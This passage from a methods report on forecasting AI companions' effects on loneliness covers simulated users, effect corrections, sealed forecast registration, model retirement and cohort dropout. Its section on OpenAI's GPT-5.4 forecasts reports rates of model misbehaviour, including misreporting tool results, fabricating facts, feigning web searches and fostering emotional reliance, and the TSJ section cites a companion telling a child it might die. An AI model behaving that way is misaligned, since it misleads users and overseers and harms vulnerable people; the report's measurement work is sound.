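new state = old state + change

where the change in each number is at most 0.2 a day in either direction, and the result has to stay between 0 and 1. The limit prevents a user from going from contented to desperate overnight. Shen and colleagues tested six companion models against 24 risks, using three versions of the user with different levels of vulnerability. That made 432 trials of 30 days each, or 12,960 simulated days.

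At the end, a judge model reads the conversations and scores the companion from 0 to 4 for safety. A companion that tells a small child it is hurt and might die scores 0, while one that explains that it is a program without a body scores 4. On 100 sample episodes, the judge agreed fairly well with three human experts (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the judge's reading of the transcripts, but it isn't evidence of what would happen to a real user, because TSJ scores the companion's behaviour and doesn't predict human outcomes.

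The claim that risks emerge over time also calls for caution. Shen and colleagues counted the trials in which the companion's average score so far was at least as high as its score on the first day. By day 30, this share was between 37.5 and 55.6 per cent, depending on the companion model. But the share starts at 100 per cent by definition, and it would fall to roughly half even if daily scores only fluctuated around a constant level, because about half of the trials would have started above that level by chance. Some companions may have become less safe, but a share near one half is weak evidence of it.

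### From a safety score to a forecast

A forecaster could still use TSJ's machinery, with several additions.

| | In TSJ | Needed for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Characters aged 3 to 29, each written to probe one risk | Adults drawn from the cohort's enrolment data |
| Comparison | None; every simulated user has a companion | Matched adults without a companion |
| Use | A conversation every day | Users who skip days, quit, return or switch apps |
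| Life outside the chat | Scenes partly chosen to bring out risks | Friendships, work, illness and bereavement at realistic rates |
| Outcome | Safety of the companion's replies | Answers to the 20-item UCLA scale at enrolment and at 36 months |
| Length | 30 days | About 1,095 days |
| Result | An average safety score | A gap in points, with a probability distribution |

The comparison group is the most important addition. The simplest approach is to run each simulated adult twice from the same starting point, once with the companion and once without, to estimate the causal effect. To predict the adjusted gap that the cohort team will publish, the forecaster also has to simulate which people become daily users.

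Cost is the main limit on how long a simulation can run. Simulating 800 people per group for three years would take about 1.75 million simulated days, 135 times as many as Shen and colleagues ran. The forecaster could simulate one week in every three months and have a model summarise the time between, but the summaries would cover most of the three years, including most of the opportunities for friendships to lapse.

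Shen and colleagues describe their characters as tools for safety testing. They do not claim that the characters represent the population, and they did not compare them with real users. A modest first test would be to run the simulation for 28 days, with and without daily personal conversations, and compare the result with the French trial. Passing would prove little, because information about the trial may be in the models' training data, but a simulator that showed loneliness rising by 15 points in a month would clearly need more work.

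### Known errors

Exaggerated effects are the easiest error to correct if the forecaster knows how large the exaggeration is. Researchers estimate this by plotting real effects against predicted ones and fitting a line. A slope of 1 means that predictions are the right size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that real effects tend to be half as large as predicted. For the strongest models in Vivalt's study, the slopes were between 0.86 and 0.90, a much smaller exaggeration than the twofold one in GPT-4's simulated survey answers. The models, topics and methods all differed, so a slope from one kind of simulator is a poor guide to another.

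Simulated people also vary too little. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe an evaluation in which twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found the same weakness in simulations of nine experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the direction and significance of the effects but missed the spread of human answers, including the extremes.

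Too little variation in simulated changes matters most for forecasts of severe harm. Suppose that average loneliness doesn't change over three years, but individual changes have an SD of 15.5 points, as a correlation of 0.7 between the first and last scores implies. About 10 per cent of people will then become lonelier by 20 points or more. If simulated changes have an SD of only 10 points, the simulated share will be about 2 per cent, even though the simulated average is correct.

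Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting how randomly the model picks its words can bring the spread of simulated answers closer to that of real people's. Forecasters can also stretch the simulated answers to match the spread in the cohort's early waves, but this can't show which people will become lonelier. When Zhang and Ma forced the twins' answers to match the distribution of human answers, individual twins matched their humans less closely. A regression correction based on some participants' real answers removed most of the error in average trait scores but hardly improved the ranking of individuals.

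Training may be part of the reason. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study that used data from about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. It found that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that the problem grows with each generation. Yet Vivalt found that newer models tend to be better at forecasting effects. If both results hold up, they are a good reason to always register a direct forecast alongside any simulation.

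Drift is the least studied of these errors, and it could be the worst for a long simulation. TSJ's limit of 0.2 a day stops sudden jumps, but it still allows a trait to go from 0 to 1 in five days. If the model that updates the user's state overestimates separation anxiety by just 0.001 a day, the error will be too small to notice after a month, but over three years it could move the trait from one end of its range to the other.

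If drift affects both groups equally, it cancels out of the gap. But only the companion users have daily conversations, so any drift from simulating conversations will look like an effect of the companion. The forecaster can test for this by giving simulated people in the comparison group a neutral daily task of similar length, such as keeping a diary about the weather. If they also become steadily lonelier, the simulator is producing at least some of the change by itself.

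### A worked correction

Suppose simulated twins of 1,600 participants produce an adjusted gap of 8 points at 36 months. Over repeated runs, the middle 80 per cent of results fall between 7 and 9 points. The figures in this example are invented unless they come from a named study.

The first step is to correct the size:

corrected gap = *a* + *b* × simulated gap

Here *b* is the slope described above, and *a* is the gap that tends to appear in real data when the simulator predicts none. Ideally, the forecaster would estimate both by running the same simulator on many studies whose results could not have been in the model's training data. Too few long-term studies of companions exist for that, so this example sets *a* to 0 and *b* to 0.5, the slope implied by the twofold exaggeration in Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments. The corrected gap is 4 points.

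The second step is to widen the interval, because the range from 7 to 9 points shows only how much the simulator's own results vary. In Vivalt's study, repeating a request changed Astra's forecasts by 0.011 SD on average, but the average error was 0.098 SD, about nine times as large. The forecaster therefore has to account for the other reasons why the published gap may differ from 4 points.

| Source of error | SD, in points | Basis |
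|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasting error | 2.4 | Astra's error in Vivalt's study, after removing sampling error (0.12 SD) |
| Moving from other experiments to three years with a companion | 2.5 | Assumed |
| Differences between users and non-users that the twins miss | 1.5 | Assumed |
| Sampling error in the cohort | 0.7 | The planned number of participants |
| Total | 3.8 | Square root of the sum of the squares |

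The total assumes that these errors are independent. For a normal distribution, the 80 per cent interval extends 1.28 SD, here about 5 points, either side of the mean. The corrected forecast is therefore a gap of 4 points with an 80 per cent interval from −1 to 9, the same as the invented forecast at the start of the report. This interval is five times as wide as the simulator's own range. The corrected forecast implies a probability of about 85 per cent that daily users will be lonelier than the comparison group.

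The two assumed figures account for more than half of the variance, and both could be too small. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* lists poor generalisation to new settings among the known weaknesses of simulated subjects, and three years of companionship is a very new setting. The slope matters even more, since using Vivalt's 0.86 instead of 0.5 would make the corrected gap about 7 points. A forecaster who can choose the slope after seeing the simulator's output can produce almost any forecast, so forecasters have to fix the slope before they run the simulator.

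A forecaster could also move the 4 points towards the 1 to 3 that the human experiments suggest. That would probably improve the forecast but make it harder to tell whether the simulator had contributed anything, so the combined estimate should be a separate forecast.

The cohort's early waves are a better source for *a* and *b*. After 3 and 12 months, the forecaster can compare the twins' predictions with the participants' real answers and issue a new, separately dated forecast for month 36. *Using large language models as a source* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives ways of combining model predictions with human data that keep estimates of an experiment's average effect unbiased. But these methods need human answers for the outcome in question, and nobody will have answers about loneliness at 36 months until 2030. Until then, the forecaster has to assume that the simulator's errors in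 the third year will resemble its errors in the first.

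## Registering forecasts so that they can be checked years later

The corrected forecast of a 4-point gap will be of little use in 2030 if nobody can tell exactly what it referred to, how the simulator produced it, or how many other forecasts the same team made. By then, the people who made it may have changed jobs, and the model will probably be unavailable. The registration therefore has to let someone outside the team score the forecast without asking anyone for more information.

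### What the record contains

1. The target quantity, including the analysis and the conditions that void the forecast.
2. The predicted distribution, as a formula or a list of quantiles. A single number doesn't show how confident the forecaster was.
3. The model and version. This means the dated snapshot, because a company can change the model behind a product name at any time.
4. The full text of the prompts, with the template that inserts each person's details.
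5. The settings, such as the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), the number of runs, the dates of the runs, and whether the model had web access.
6. The raw outputs, unedited, including refusals and answers that the code could not read.
7. The code that turns those outputs into the forecast, including any correction for exaggerated effects.
8. The baseline forecasts, also as distributions, with the source of every number.
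9. The scoring rule, with a script that applies it.
10. The rules for amendments: who may make them, until when, and for what reasons. An amendment should never overwrite the original, and both versions should be scored.

The record should also list which outcome data already exist and who has seen them. In a cohort that enrols people over six months, the first participants will answer follow-up surveys before the last ones enrol.

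### Time stamps, hashes and seals

For most forecasts, a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted is enough, because it dates the record and keeps a copy that the author can't quietly change.

A forecaster who wants to keep a file private can instead register its cryptographic hash. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The forecaster posts the hash in a dated public record and keeps the file. When the forecaster releases the file in 2030, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed.

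Hashing a forecast file has some pitfalls. If the file contains only a short sentence such as "the gap will be 4 points", a reader can hash the sentence with every plausible number until one matches, so the forecaster should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Opening the file and saving it again may change the hash even if the words stay the same. If every copy of the file is lost, it can't be recovered from the hash. A hash also proves only that the file existed by a certain date, not that the named model produced its contents.

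Sealing a forecast is better than publishing it when participants or cohort staff might see it and change their behavior. Sealing also stops rival forecasters from copying the number and keeps it out of the training data of models that will make later forecasts. The prompts for digital twins need sealing in any case, because they contain real people's survey answers.

Publishing a forecast also lets critics find mistakes while there is still time to register a better one, and stops anyone from hiding the forecast if it turns out to be wrong. I would publish everything except the predicted distribution and the personal data, and set a date for unsealing the distribution. The best date is after the last participant has answered but before anyone has analysed the answers, so that the forecaster must reveal the distribution without knowing whether it was right.

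### The Baltimore Area Survey

The closest precedent is a survey of adults in Baltimore City and the surrounding Baltimore County. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built a simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, working in the weeks between finishing the 2026 questionnaire and sending it out. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, and the model then answered 22 questions that were not in the previous year's set. They registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, and 1,161 residents later answered the real survey.

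The main tests compared the order of the questions in the simulation with their order among residents, for example when ranked by average answer. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship.

| What the questions were ranked by | Final analysis | As registered | One half of the residents against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
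| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The simulation passed four of the six tests in the final analysis, failing on variance and ideology. The ideology failure was partly due to noise, since even two random halves of the real sample barely agreed on that order. The variance failure was real, because the simulated residents were too alike. Every one of them answered "Never" when asked how often they cycled.

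Some individual predictions were far off. The simulation predicted that 85 per cent of residents would say they walked "a few times a week", but only 16 per cent gave that answer, and most walked less. It predicted that 75 per cent would prefer to stay in their current home, but only 30 per cent did. It also predicted that 4 per cent would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the figure was 56 per cent.

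The "as registered" column exists because the code behind the registered predictions mistakenly discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. Bafna and colleagues had kept the raw outputs, so they could repair the predictions without running the model again, and they reported both versions. The repair changed the result of one test, employment, from fail to pass. It also moved the ideology correlation from 0.36 to 0.08, since a few questions can matter a lot when there are only 22.

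A forecast over several years would need four changes to this design. The first is to register distributions instead of the single values that Bafna and colleagues registered. Single values are fine for ranking questions, but a companion forecast concerns the size of one gap, and the simulation predicted sizes poorly. It usually got the direction of group differences right, but when Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of those differences, only the city–county ranking held up.

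Baselines also belong in the registration. Bafna and colleagues added theirs after seeing the results. Two simple predictions from the 2025 data did far worse than GPT-4.1 on average answers (0.22 and 0.19), but one did better on variance (0.43 against 0.31). Readers have to trust that nobody tried other baselines first, and over three years there would be many more opportunities to do so.

The third change is a rule for questions that the survey drops. In Baltimore, a planned test of differences by access to transport became impossible when the 2026 survey left out the question that defined the groups. Losing one test out of seven did little harm there, but a companion forecast may have only one main outcome.

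The last change concerns answers copied from the prompt. The question about whether residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours turned out to have been in the 2025 survey too, so each prompt already contained an answer, and every simulated resident repeated it. The simulation predicted that 64 per cent would have opened their windows, but the real figure had fallen to 37.5 per cent. The simulated residents also copied their answers to six transport questions that Bafna and colleagues had set aside for a separate check. Real answers to those six hardly changed between the years, so the copied answers looked like accurate predictions.

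Copied answers are a serious problem for digital twins in a cohort. If each twin sees its human's loneliness answers from enrolment and repeats them at month 36, a regression that adjusts for loneliness at enrolment will find a gap of exactly zero. The registered forecast will then be equivalent to predicting no change. A forecaster can check for this before registering by counting how many twins give the same score at both times.

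### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI has registered forecasts of how its models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release.

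Williams and colleagues filed the first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. By then the model was in use and the measurement period, 7 to 21 days after release, was over. They report that nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April. By that account the April forecasts were blind, but the company's statement is the only evidence outsiders have.

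The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a simple baseline, in which each kind of misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model, GPT-5.2. The March forecasts scored slightly worse than this baseline on average. The April forecasts scored better, though not significantly.

After seeing the results, the team found a copying error in the baseline. The registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, but the correct figure was 267.7. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3, so the error made the baseline look much worse than it was. With the correct number, the simulation again scored slightly worse than the baseline. The team also corrected a mistake in a second baseline, which used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The simulation still beat this second baseline, but Williams and colleagues no longer call the result confirmatory.

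| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |

The largest miss, in the first row, was an underestimate by a factor of 21, which Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the real product rather than to changes in what users asked. The second row is the closest to AI companionship, and both of its forecasts were about a third of the true rate. But the last row shows that the simulation could do very well when behaviour changed, and it beat the previous rate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of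 at least 1.5.

For forecasts that span years, the most important change to OpenAI's procedure would be to keep the forecasters away from the outcome data. OpenAI made the forecasts, held the results and amended the forecasts after the results existed. In a cohort study, a separate team can hold the outcome data and log who opens it. A script should also copy baseline figures directly from their source, since a typing mistake made in 2027 would be much harder to trace in 2030.

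The measuring instrument would also have to remain usable, as a printed loneliness questionnaire does. The checks on GPT-5.4's replies used GPT-5. Outside researchers who built a similar check would soon be unable to run it, because OpenAI is due to withdraw GPT-5 from its standard service for developers on 11 December 2026.

### Registering for the next model

Registration stops people from changing a forecast afterwards, but they can still tune it beforehand. Someone who wants an alarming forecast about AI companions can try 50 prompts in an afternoon and register the most alarming result. This is similar to *p*-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

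*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop a method on existing models, register it with a rule defining which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released. They can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register the method.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where the true effect was zero. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which predate public chatbots. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive food diaries contained fewer calories, although the second day was no lower on average. They ran 11 versions of the method on 20 models. When a version produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the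 diaries.

They also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Six of the seven false effects found on the previous model disappeared with Grok 4.20.

The diary result is weak evidence about whether a prompt that really biases one model will bias the next. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 diaries. A model that chose at random between the two days would reach 53 about 31 per cent of the time, so a lucky result would fail to recur about 69 per cent of the time even if the next model were identical. The observed failure rate was 73 per cent. The procedure is still useful because it blocks lucky results.

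Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one version that produced a false effect, and a researcher free to search would have found it.

Tuning matters less if a forecast will eventually be scored, because a forecast tuned to be alarming will probably score badly. But there will be no score for three years, and people may act on the forecast in the meantime. The extra wait is almost negligible here, with a median of about ten days in Thomas and colleagues' data. The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, and it should specify what happens if the new model refuses the task. Thomas and colleagues excluded a model if more than half of its answers were invalid.

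### When the model is retired

OpenAI will shut down the exact version of GPT-4.1 used in Baltimore on 14 January 2027, about six months after Bafna and colleagues registered its predictions. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced this shutdown only three months ahead. In one thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user objects to a shutdown "without required notice".

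Hosted models are normally retired quickly. Of the dated text models on OpenAI's current retirement list, GPT-4o mini will have lasted longest, at just under 30 months. A forecaster who registers in 2027 should assume that a hosted model will be retired before the cohort results are published.

After a simulator is retired, its forecasts can still be scored because the registered distribution stays the same, but people can no longer repair mistakes, check that the outputs are genuine, or run new queries. If Bafna and colleagues had kept only their summary tables and found the coding error in 2030, they could not have fixed it.

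The forecaster can avoid most of this by running the simulation while the model still exists, for every outcome and wave and for any versions of the questionnaire that the cohort might switch to. An outside researcher should also rerun a random sample of the prompts within a few weeks and confirm that the answers resemble the registered ones. The record must include the text of the prompts. OpenAI has let developers store reusable prompts on its servers and refer to them by name, but that service is due to end on 30 November 2026. Fine-tuned models, which a researcher has trained further on their own data, disappear along with the model they were built on. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but relying on that for three years would be risky.

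The companion model can become unavailable, as can the model that simulates the user. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after once restoring it at some subscribers' request (OpenAI, 2026). A simulation in which one model plays the user and another plays the companion therefore needs a saved record of both.

### Counting every entry, and keeping someone in charge

Sealed forecasts make it easy to cheat by registering many and publicising only the most accurate one. If someone seals ten forecasts of the loneliness gap, at −4, −2, 0 and so on up to 14 points, one of them will be within a point of any cohort result between −5 and 15. If the other nine stay sealed, the forecaster will look skilled.

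Thomas and colleagues note that registries offer some protection. AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical submissions, and the OSF makes every registration public when its embargo ends. Neither measure stops someone from spreading entries across several registries or accounts. A better safeguard for a cohort study is for its team to keep the only official list of forecasts. Forecasters submit entries by a closing date, and the team immediately publishes the number of entries from each group. In 2030, it scores every forecast on the list and no others.

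Staff turnover is a more likely risk. A doctoral student who writes the code in 2027 will probably have left by 2030, and may be the only person with the password to the sealed file. The record should belong to an institutional account, and at least two organisations should hold the file. The forecaster can also test the handover by giving the record and some invented cohort data to someone outside the team. If that person can't calculate the score without help, the instructions need more work.

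### Open or closed, frozen or updated

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a copy. An archived copy can't be retired, so researchers can still run it in 2030, although different hardware may produce slightly different answers. They could also apply exactly the same simulator to a second cohort and build up a record of the simulator's accuracy.

The case for closed models is accuracy, since Vivalt found that newer models forecast effects better, as did Lippert and colleagues. If the strongest model available is closed, a forecast from a weaker open one may fail because of the model's limits rather than those of simulation itself. I would use the strongest model for the main forecast and register a second one from an open model. Running both costs little compared with a cohort study, and if both fail, researchers can at least examine the open model's internals to find out why.

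A simulator frozen in 2027 gives a clean test of a three-year forecast, but by 2030 it will be old and few people may care how it did. Yearly entries from newer models stay relevant, but they are easier to get right. If the published gap is 3 points at 24 months, an entry from late 2029 that predicts 3.2 points at 36 months is weak evidence of forecasting ability, even if it proves correct.

An earlier forecast and a later update are both worth having as long as each is kept separate, with its own date, model, data and baseline. The 2029 entry can't replace the 2027 entry or be averaged with it. An open frozen model is useful because each year the forecaster can run the old model on the new data and the new model on the old data. If only the new data improve the forecast, the newer model has not contributed to the improvement.

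### A registration for the running example

In the registration below, the forecaster fixes the method in June 2027, then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The model and organisations are invented, and the forecast comes from the correction worked through earlier.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Adjusted difference in average loneliness (20-item UCLA scale, rescaled from 0 to 100) between daily AI companion users and the comparison group, 36 months after time zero; full cohort definition attached |
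| Dates | Method registered 30 June 2027; forecast registered 30 September 2027 |
| Existing data | Forecasters have the answers from enrolment and use during the first 28 days. The cohort team holds some answers from months 1, 3 and 6 and has shown them to no forecaster |
| Predicted distribution | Normal, with a mean of 4 points and an SD of 3.8; 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at −0.9, 4.0 and 8.9 |
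| Model | "Model X", snapshot of 14 August 2027, the first release after 30 June from four named developers that accepts the full prompt. If none had appeared by 1 September, the newest eligible model from June |
| Reasons to reject a model | More than half of the answers are invalid, or more than half of the twins repeat their enrolment score exactly; the next eligible model then takes its place, or the newest one from June that passes |
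| Prompts | Full text attached. Each twin sees its enrolment loneliness as a total, not item by item, to discourage copying |
| Settings | Temperature 1; ten runs per person; no web access; date of every run recorded |
| Raw outputs | 48,000 simulated questionnaires (1,600 people, ten runs, at months 3, 12 and 36), sealed because the files contain personal data |
| Code | Corrected gap = 0 + 0.5 × simulated gap. The simulated gap was 8 points. The slope and the SD of 3.8 were fixed in June |
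| Baselines | No gap, and a gap of 2 points based on the short experiments; both normal with an SD of 3.8 |
| Scoring rule | Continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the whole predicted distribution lies from the result; script attached |
| Missing answers | Cohort team's dropout plan of June 2027, attached |
| Amendments | Clerical corrections only, from stored outputs, each with a date and a reason; both versions scored. Any new run is a new entry |
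| Seal | Hash of the distribution and raw outputs posted on 30 September 2027; file opens on 1 September 2030, after the last answers and before the analysis |
| Other entries by this team | Two: a direct forecast from Model X, and twins from an open-weight model |
| Custodians | The university library and the cohort's data office, each with a full copy and the password; the data office runs the scoring script |
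| Resolution | As in the attached cohort definition |

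## Handling dropout and missing results

In the running example, some participants will not answer the loneliness questionnaire in 2030, and those who do may be lonelier or less lonely than the rest. The cohort team therefore has to write the dropout plan before anyone knows who will leave.

### Four kinds of loss

A participant can leave the study, leave the website that recruited her, stop using her AI companion, or lose it when the product shuts down. Researchers often call all of these dropout, but they have different consequences.

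| Event | Is her 36-month answer missing? | Effect on the target quantity |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves the study | Yes, unless she returns for the last wave | None, but researchers must estimate it from fewer answers |
| She leaves the recruitment website | Yes, if the website is the only way to reach her | None, but researchers must estimate it from fewer answers |
| She stops using her companion | No | She stays in the daily-user group, so the effects of quitting are part of the result |
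| The product closes | No | The same, unless the forecast is about that product alone, in which case its own voiding rule applies |

Drug trials also distinguish between stopping a treatment and leaving the study. ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for testing medicines, classes stopping a treatment as an "intercurrent event", and researchers must decide how to handle it when they define what they are estimating (ICH, 2020). Leaving the trial only produces missing data. ICH's training material also counts death as an intercurrent event, which is why the running example covers only people still alive.

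If researchers send questionnaires through the product they are studying, people who stop using the product can easily drop out of the study too. *Collecting Real-World Data via an In-Home Smart Medication Dispenser* describes surveys delivered by a device that patients used for their pills. After one year 68.3 per cent were still using the device, and after two years 51 per cent were. The rest had stopped getting the surveys. A cohort study that surveyed people inside a companion app would lose everyone who quit, including those who quit because the companion made them feel worse.

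### Who went missing from the Character.AI study

*Living with AI Companions* lost 743 of its 1,182 participants (62.9 per cent) in a year. Nearly all of them, about 704 people or 59.5 per cent of the original sample, were no longer active on Prolific when the second survey opened, so the dropout doesn't show a widespread loss of interest. About 92 per cent of the roughly 478 people the researchers could still reach took part.

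An earlier study of vaccination attitudes, *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* (2019), had a similar response rate among the people it could reach. After a year, 97 per cent of those still active on Prolific completed the second survey. But 79 per cent of its sample were still active, compared with 40 per cent of the Character.AI users, so it kept 77 per cent overall.

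Dropout in the Character.AI study was not random, so it could bias the results even if people dropped out only because they had left a website. The odds of returning were about 37 per cent lower for each additional SD of initial engagement with chatbots, and about 27 per cent lower for each additional SD of well-being. Single people were more likely to return. The strongest predictor was experience on Prolific, with the odds of returning doubling for each additional SD of previously approved tasks.

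A forecast that well-being will decline can appear correct merely because of who returns for the second survey. The average of the six well-being items fell by about 0.4 points, from 4.79 in the first survey to 4.40 in the second. But the first average covers all 1,182 participants, while the second covers only the 439 who returned, and those 439 probably had lower well-being to begin with.

Multiplying the regression coefficient for well-being (−0.32) by the share of people lost (0.629) roughly estimates the size of this effect. It suggests that the returners started about 0.2 SD below the full sample, or 0.27 points on the seven-point scale. The second average would therefore have been about 0.27 points lower than the first even if nobody's well-being had changed, so about two thirds of the apparent decline could come from the change in who answered. A simulator that predicted a fall of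 0.4 points would seem perfectly accurate even if participants' well-being had fallen by only about 0.1.

The study's main models avoid this error because they account for each returning participant's earlier well-being, but a forecaster who copies the averages from the table would make it. The target quantity for a forecast of change should compare the same people at both times.

Averages in the same wave can also cover different groups. The second-wave figures for self-disclosure include only the 331 people who still used chatbots. Agreement that it is possible to be "more personal" with a chatbot fell only slightly, from 5.05 to 4.93. Counting the 108 people who had stopped as zero, as the study's main models do, lowers the second figure to about 3.7. Both versions are defensible, but a forecast of "little change" would be accurate only if the people who stopped are excluded.

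### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing answers by why they are missing. Metten, Costet and colleagues (2022) give the standard definitions in *Inverse probability weighting to handle attrition in cohort studies*. Answers are missing completely at random if the chance of answering is unrelated to anything about the person. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the researchers have recorded, such as loneliness at enrolment. They are missing not at random if it depends on something unrecorded, including the missing answer itself.

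Suppose people who were lonely in 2027 are more likely to keep answering, but among people with the same earlier records, those who are lonely in 2030 answer as often as everyone else. The missing 2030 answers are then missing at random, and researchers can use the earlier records to correct for the loss. But if a man stops answering in 2029 because he has become too lonely to bother, his answers are missing not at random, and his earlier records may not show it. Goldberg, Bolt and Davidson (2021), in *Data Missing Not at Random in Mobile Health Research*, point out that researchers usually cannot tell which kind of missing data they have.

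Each common method therefore depends on an assumption.

| Method | What researchers do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Give more weight to respondents who resemble the people lost | Answers are missing at random, the model of who responds is right, and every kind of person had some chance of responding |
| Multiple imputation | Fill in each missing answer several times from a statistical model, analyse every completed dataset and combine the results | Answers are missing at random and the model of the answers is right |
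| Heckman selection model | Model who responds and what they answer together, allowing the two to share unmeasured causes | The errors follow the assumed distribution, and ideally something affects responding but has no direct effect on the outcome |
| Worst-case bounds | Replace missing answers with the most extreme possible values | Nothing about why people left |

**Weighting.** Suppose a study has 1,000 daily users, 400 of whom were lonely at enrolment. After three years, 60 per cent of the lonely group and 30 per cent of the others respond, with average scores of 60 and 40. Respondents average 51.4, but the average for all 1,000 is 48. Counting each respondent from the lonely group as 1.67 people and each of the others as 3.33 brings the average back to 48.

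Weighting matters less for estimating a gap between groups than for estimating a level. Metten and colleagues simulated cohorts of 1,000 people in which about 60 per cent responded, and estimated the association between an exposure and an outcome. Weighting did not reduce bias compared with a regression on the respondents alone, and it was less precise. The regression already adjusted for the main confounders, as the one in the running example does. But the simulated exposure had the same effect on everyone. If companions do more harm to people who live alone, and those people drop out more, weighting could still improve the estimate of the average gap.

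Multiple imputation can use answers from waves between enrolment and the end of the study. Soullier, de La Rochebrochard and Bouyer (2010), in *Multiple imputation for estimation of an occurrence rate in cohorts with attrition*, recommend it for this reason. If a participant's loneliness score rose from 40 to 70 by month 24 and she then left, multiple imputation can use that rise to estimate her score at month 36, whereas a regression that adjusts only for loneliness at enrolment cannot.

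The cohort team should not use a language model to fill in missing answers. A digital twin of a participant who has left could easily produce plausible answers, but the team would then be scoring the simulator partly against its own output, or against that of a similar model with the same errors.

**Selection models.** The Character.AI researchers used a Heckman correction, which addresses unmeasured differences between people who respond and people who don't. In its simplest form,

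average error among respondents = *ρ* × *σ* × *λ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between the unmeasured causes of responding and those of loneliness, *σ* is the SD of the unexplained part of loneliness, and *λ* grows as the chance of responding falls. With a *ρ* of 0.3 and a *σ* of 20 points, respondents' average loneliness would be about 6 points too high at 37.1 per cent retention and 2 points too high at 80 per cent.

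To estimate *ρ* convincingly, researchers need a variable that affects whether people respond but has no direct effect on the outcome. *Living with AI Companions* used the number of approved Prolific tasks, which it included in the model of who returned but not in the models of well-being or time with others. This number strongly predicted returning, but people who complete many online surveys may also spend more time at home. The correction term was close to zero for well-being and clearly positive for time spent with people in person (0.15 to 0.18). The positive term could mean that people who returned saw more of others than similar people who didn't return, or just that frequent survey-takers go out less, and the model can't distinguish between these explanations.

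### Working out the bounds

Worst-case bounds show how much the data establish without any such assumption. If a share *r* of the cohort responds, and a share *p* of the respondents are often lonely, then

lowest possible share = *r* × *p*

highest possible share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

If 37.1 per cent of people respond, as in the Character.AI study, and 30 per cent of those respondents are often lonely, then between 11.1 and 74.0 per cent of the full sample are often lonely. The low figure assumes that none of the missing people are often lonely, and the high figure assumes that all of them are. If 80 per cent respond and 30 per cent of them are often lonely, the range narrows to between 24 and 44 per cent.

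| Forecast share often lonely | 37.1% respond (range 11.1–74.0%) | 80% respond (range 24–44%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 20% | Possible | Ruled out |
| 30% | Possible | Possible |
| 40% | Possible | Possible |
| 60% | Possible | Ruled out |
| 80% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

At the lower retention rate, forecasts of 20 per cent and 60 per cent would both fit the data. At 80 per cent retention neither would, but it would still be impossible to tell from the data whether a forecast of 30 per cent or one of 40 was right. The range is as wide as the share of people missing, so a cohort would need more than 90 per cent retention to be sure of separating forecasts 10 points apart. Sampling error widens these ranges further.

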